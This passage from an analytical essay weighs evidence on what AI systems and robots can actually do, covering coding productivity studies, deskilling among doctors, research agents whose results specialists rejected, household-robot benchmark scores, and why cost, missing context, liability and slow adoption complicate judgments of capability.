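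According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. With a 180% increase, developers did more than twice as much coding per release as before.

One explanation is that writing code is only part of making software. Suppose AI made coding 2.8 times as fast and changed nothing else. If coding had been 36% of the work, a release would take

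0.36 ÷ 2.8 + 0.64 ≈ 0.77

of the previous time, and developers could produce 30% more releases. Deciding what to build, testing it and agreeing on changes would take up most of the rest. The figures could also mean that developers used AI to write code with little value. Either way, a large advantage in producing code became a much smaller one in finished products, and users did not obviously want more of them.

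None of these studies measures what workers can do when they lose AI after getting used to it. Margondai and colleagues describe a colonoscopy study that tried to. Working without AI, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before AI became routine in their clinics and in 22.4% afterwards. The doctors may have lost some skill, but the study can't establish the cause because it included only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many growths a doctor finds.

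People and AI together can also do worse than the better of the two alone. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments in which this happened often. Most of the experiments used simpler systems than today's language models, but the problem could plausibly occur with newer models too, because a person who can't tell when the AI is right may overrule its good answers and accept its bad ones.

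### Research without a known answer

Research results are especially hard to judge because nobody has a correct answer to compare them with. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions from unpublished papers, which the papers' researchers had already worked on but for which the agents could not have found published answers. In two case studies, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, and the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

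The agents could therefore build and run experiments, but they couldn't produce research that specialists accepted. This fits Perona's remark at the MIT panel about machines and biologists. But two cases are too few to show how often agents fail, and the judges may have favoured their own approach to the question. A useful check would be to have the same judges assess a human newcomer's attempt without knowing who made it.

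### Robots in the home

The most widely quoted figure about robots' practical ability is 12%, which Margondai and colleagues describe as robots' success rate on real household tasks. They take it from the 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index, a yearly survey of AI research and development.

The figure probably comes from the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, in which teams trained programs to do 50 household tasks. The winning program completed about 12% of its attempts, and scored 26% when partial progress counted. If this is the source, the tasks were realistic, but the robot and its surroundings were simulated. A real robot would also have to cope with worn grippers, slippery plates and cameras that go out of focus.

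The contest helps show whether a robot's failures come from its body or its control. The organisers supplied 10,000 examples in which people had steered the same simulated robot through the tasks. Its body was therefore good enough, and the programs failed mainly because they controlled it less well than people did. Margondai and colleagues show a human score of 100% beside the 12%, but they assumed that score because people routinely do these tasks, and did not measure it.

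Real robots do better when the task is narrow. The robotics company Physical Intelligence (2025), in *A VLA that Learns from Experience*, reported that its robots could fold laundry in real homes, assemble boxes and make espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, further training on the robots' own attempts roughly halved the failure rate. The company reported these results itself, as Gobano did for its towel-folding machine.

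The language models that did so badly at loading a dishwasher in the humanoid robot test faced a harder problem, because they had no specialised training for the task. A towel-folding machine and a general-purpose model can therefore give very different impressions of the field. Moravec's paradox still holds best for a machine that has to do whatever needs doing in an unfamiliar kitchen, and less well for one that repeats a single task all day, which is enough for many factories and laundries.

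### When inability is not the obstacle

A low rate of automation can have several causes, and only some are evidence that people are more capable. The dishwasher is the clearest case of inability. The models failed even though they had the instructions and a body to control, and nobody had to trust them with real dishes. The 2026 results on the Remote Labor Index are nearly as clear, since the agents had plenty of time and computing power, although they lacked some of the right software.

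Cost is harder to separate from ability because failed attempts also cost money. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every project, each project that passed would have cost

$150 ÷ 0.158 ≈ $950,

while the freelancers charged an average of $633. Someone would also have had to pick out the successful work. The actual cost was lower, because many attempts did not use the whole budget, and a client who knew which projects suited the model could save money today. An increase in the success rate would lower the cost of each accepted project even if the price per attempt stayed the same.

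Missing context can make a capable system look incapable. A model that writes a poor report because nobody has told it about last month's meeting may write a good one after reading the minutes. GPT-5's lower scores with shorter instructions reflect both missing context and a weakness in the model, since some of the missing information was in the files and a good employee would have looked for it. An employer could separate these causes by giving the model everything an employee knows and seeing how much its work improves.

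Liability matters most in work such as radiology, where a hospital may keep a doctor in charge even if a program is more accurate on average, because someone has to answer for its mistakes. Predictability can matter as much as accuracy here. Prunty and colleagues argue that a weaker system whose failures people can anticipate may be easier to use than a stronger one that fails unexpectedly. If a hospital knew which scans were difficult for the program, it could send those to a doctor. Otherwise a doctor has to check them all, which uses up much of the time the program saves.

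Adoption can be slow even when a technology works. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because companies had to change their rules and habits. So if an office doesn't use AI in 2026, that is poor evidence that AI couldn't do the work. Heavy use doesn't prove ability either. In METR's study, developers who used AI in 2025 took longer but thought they had saved time.
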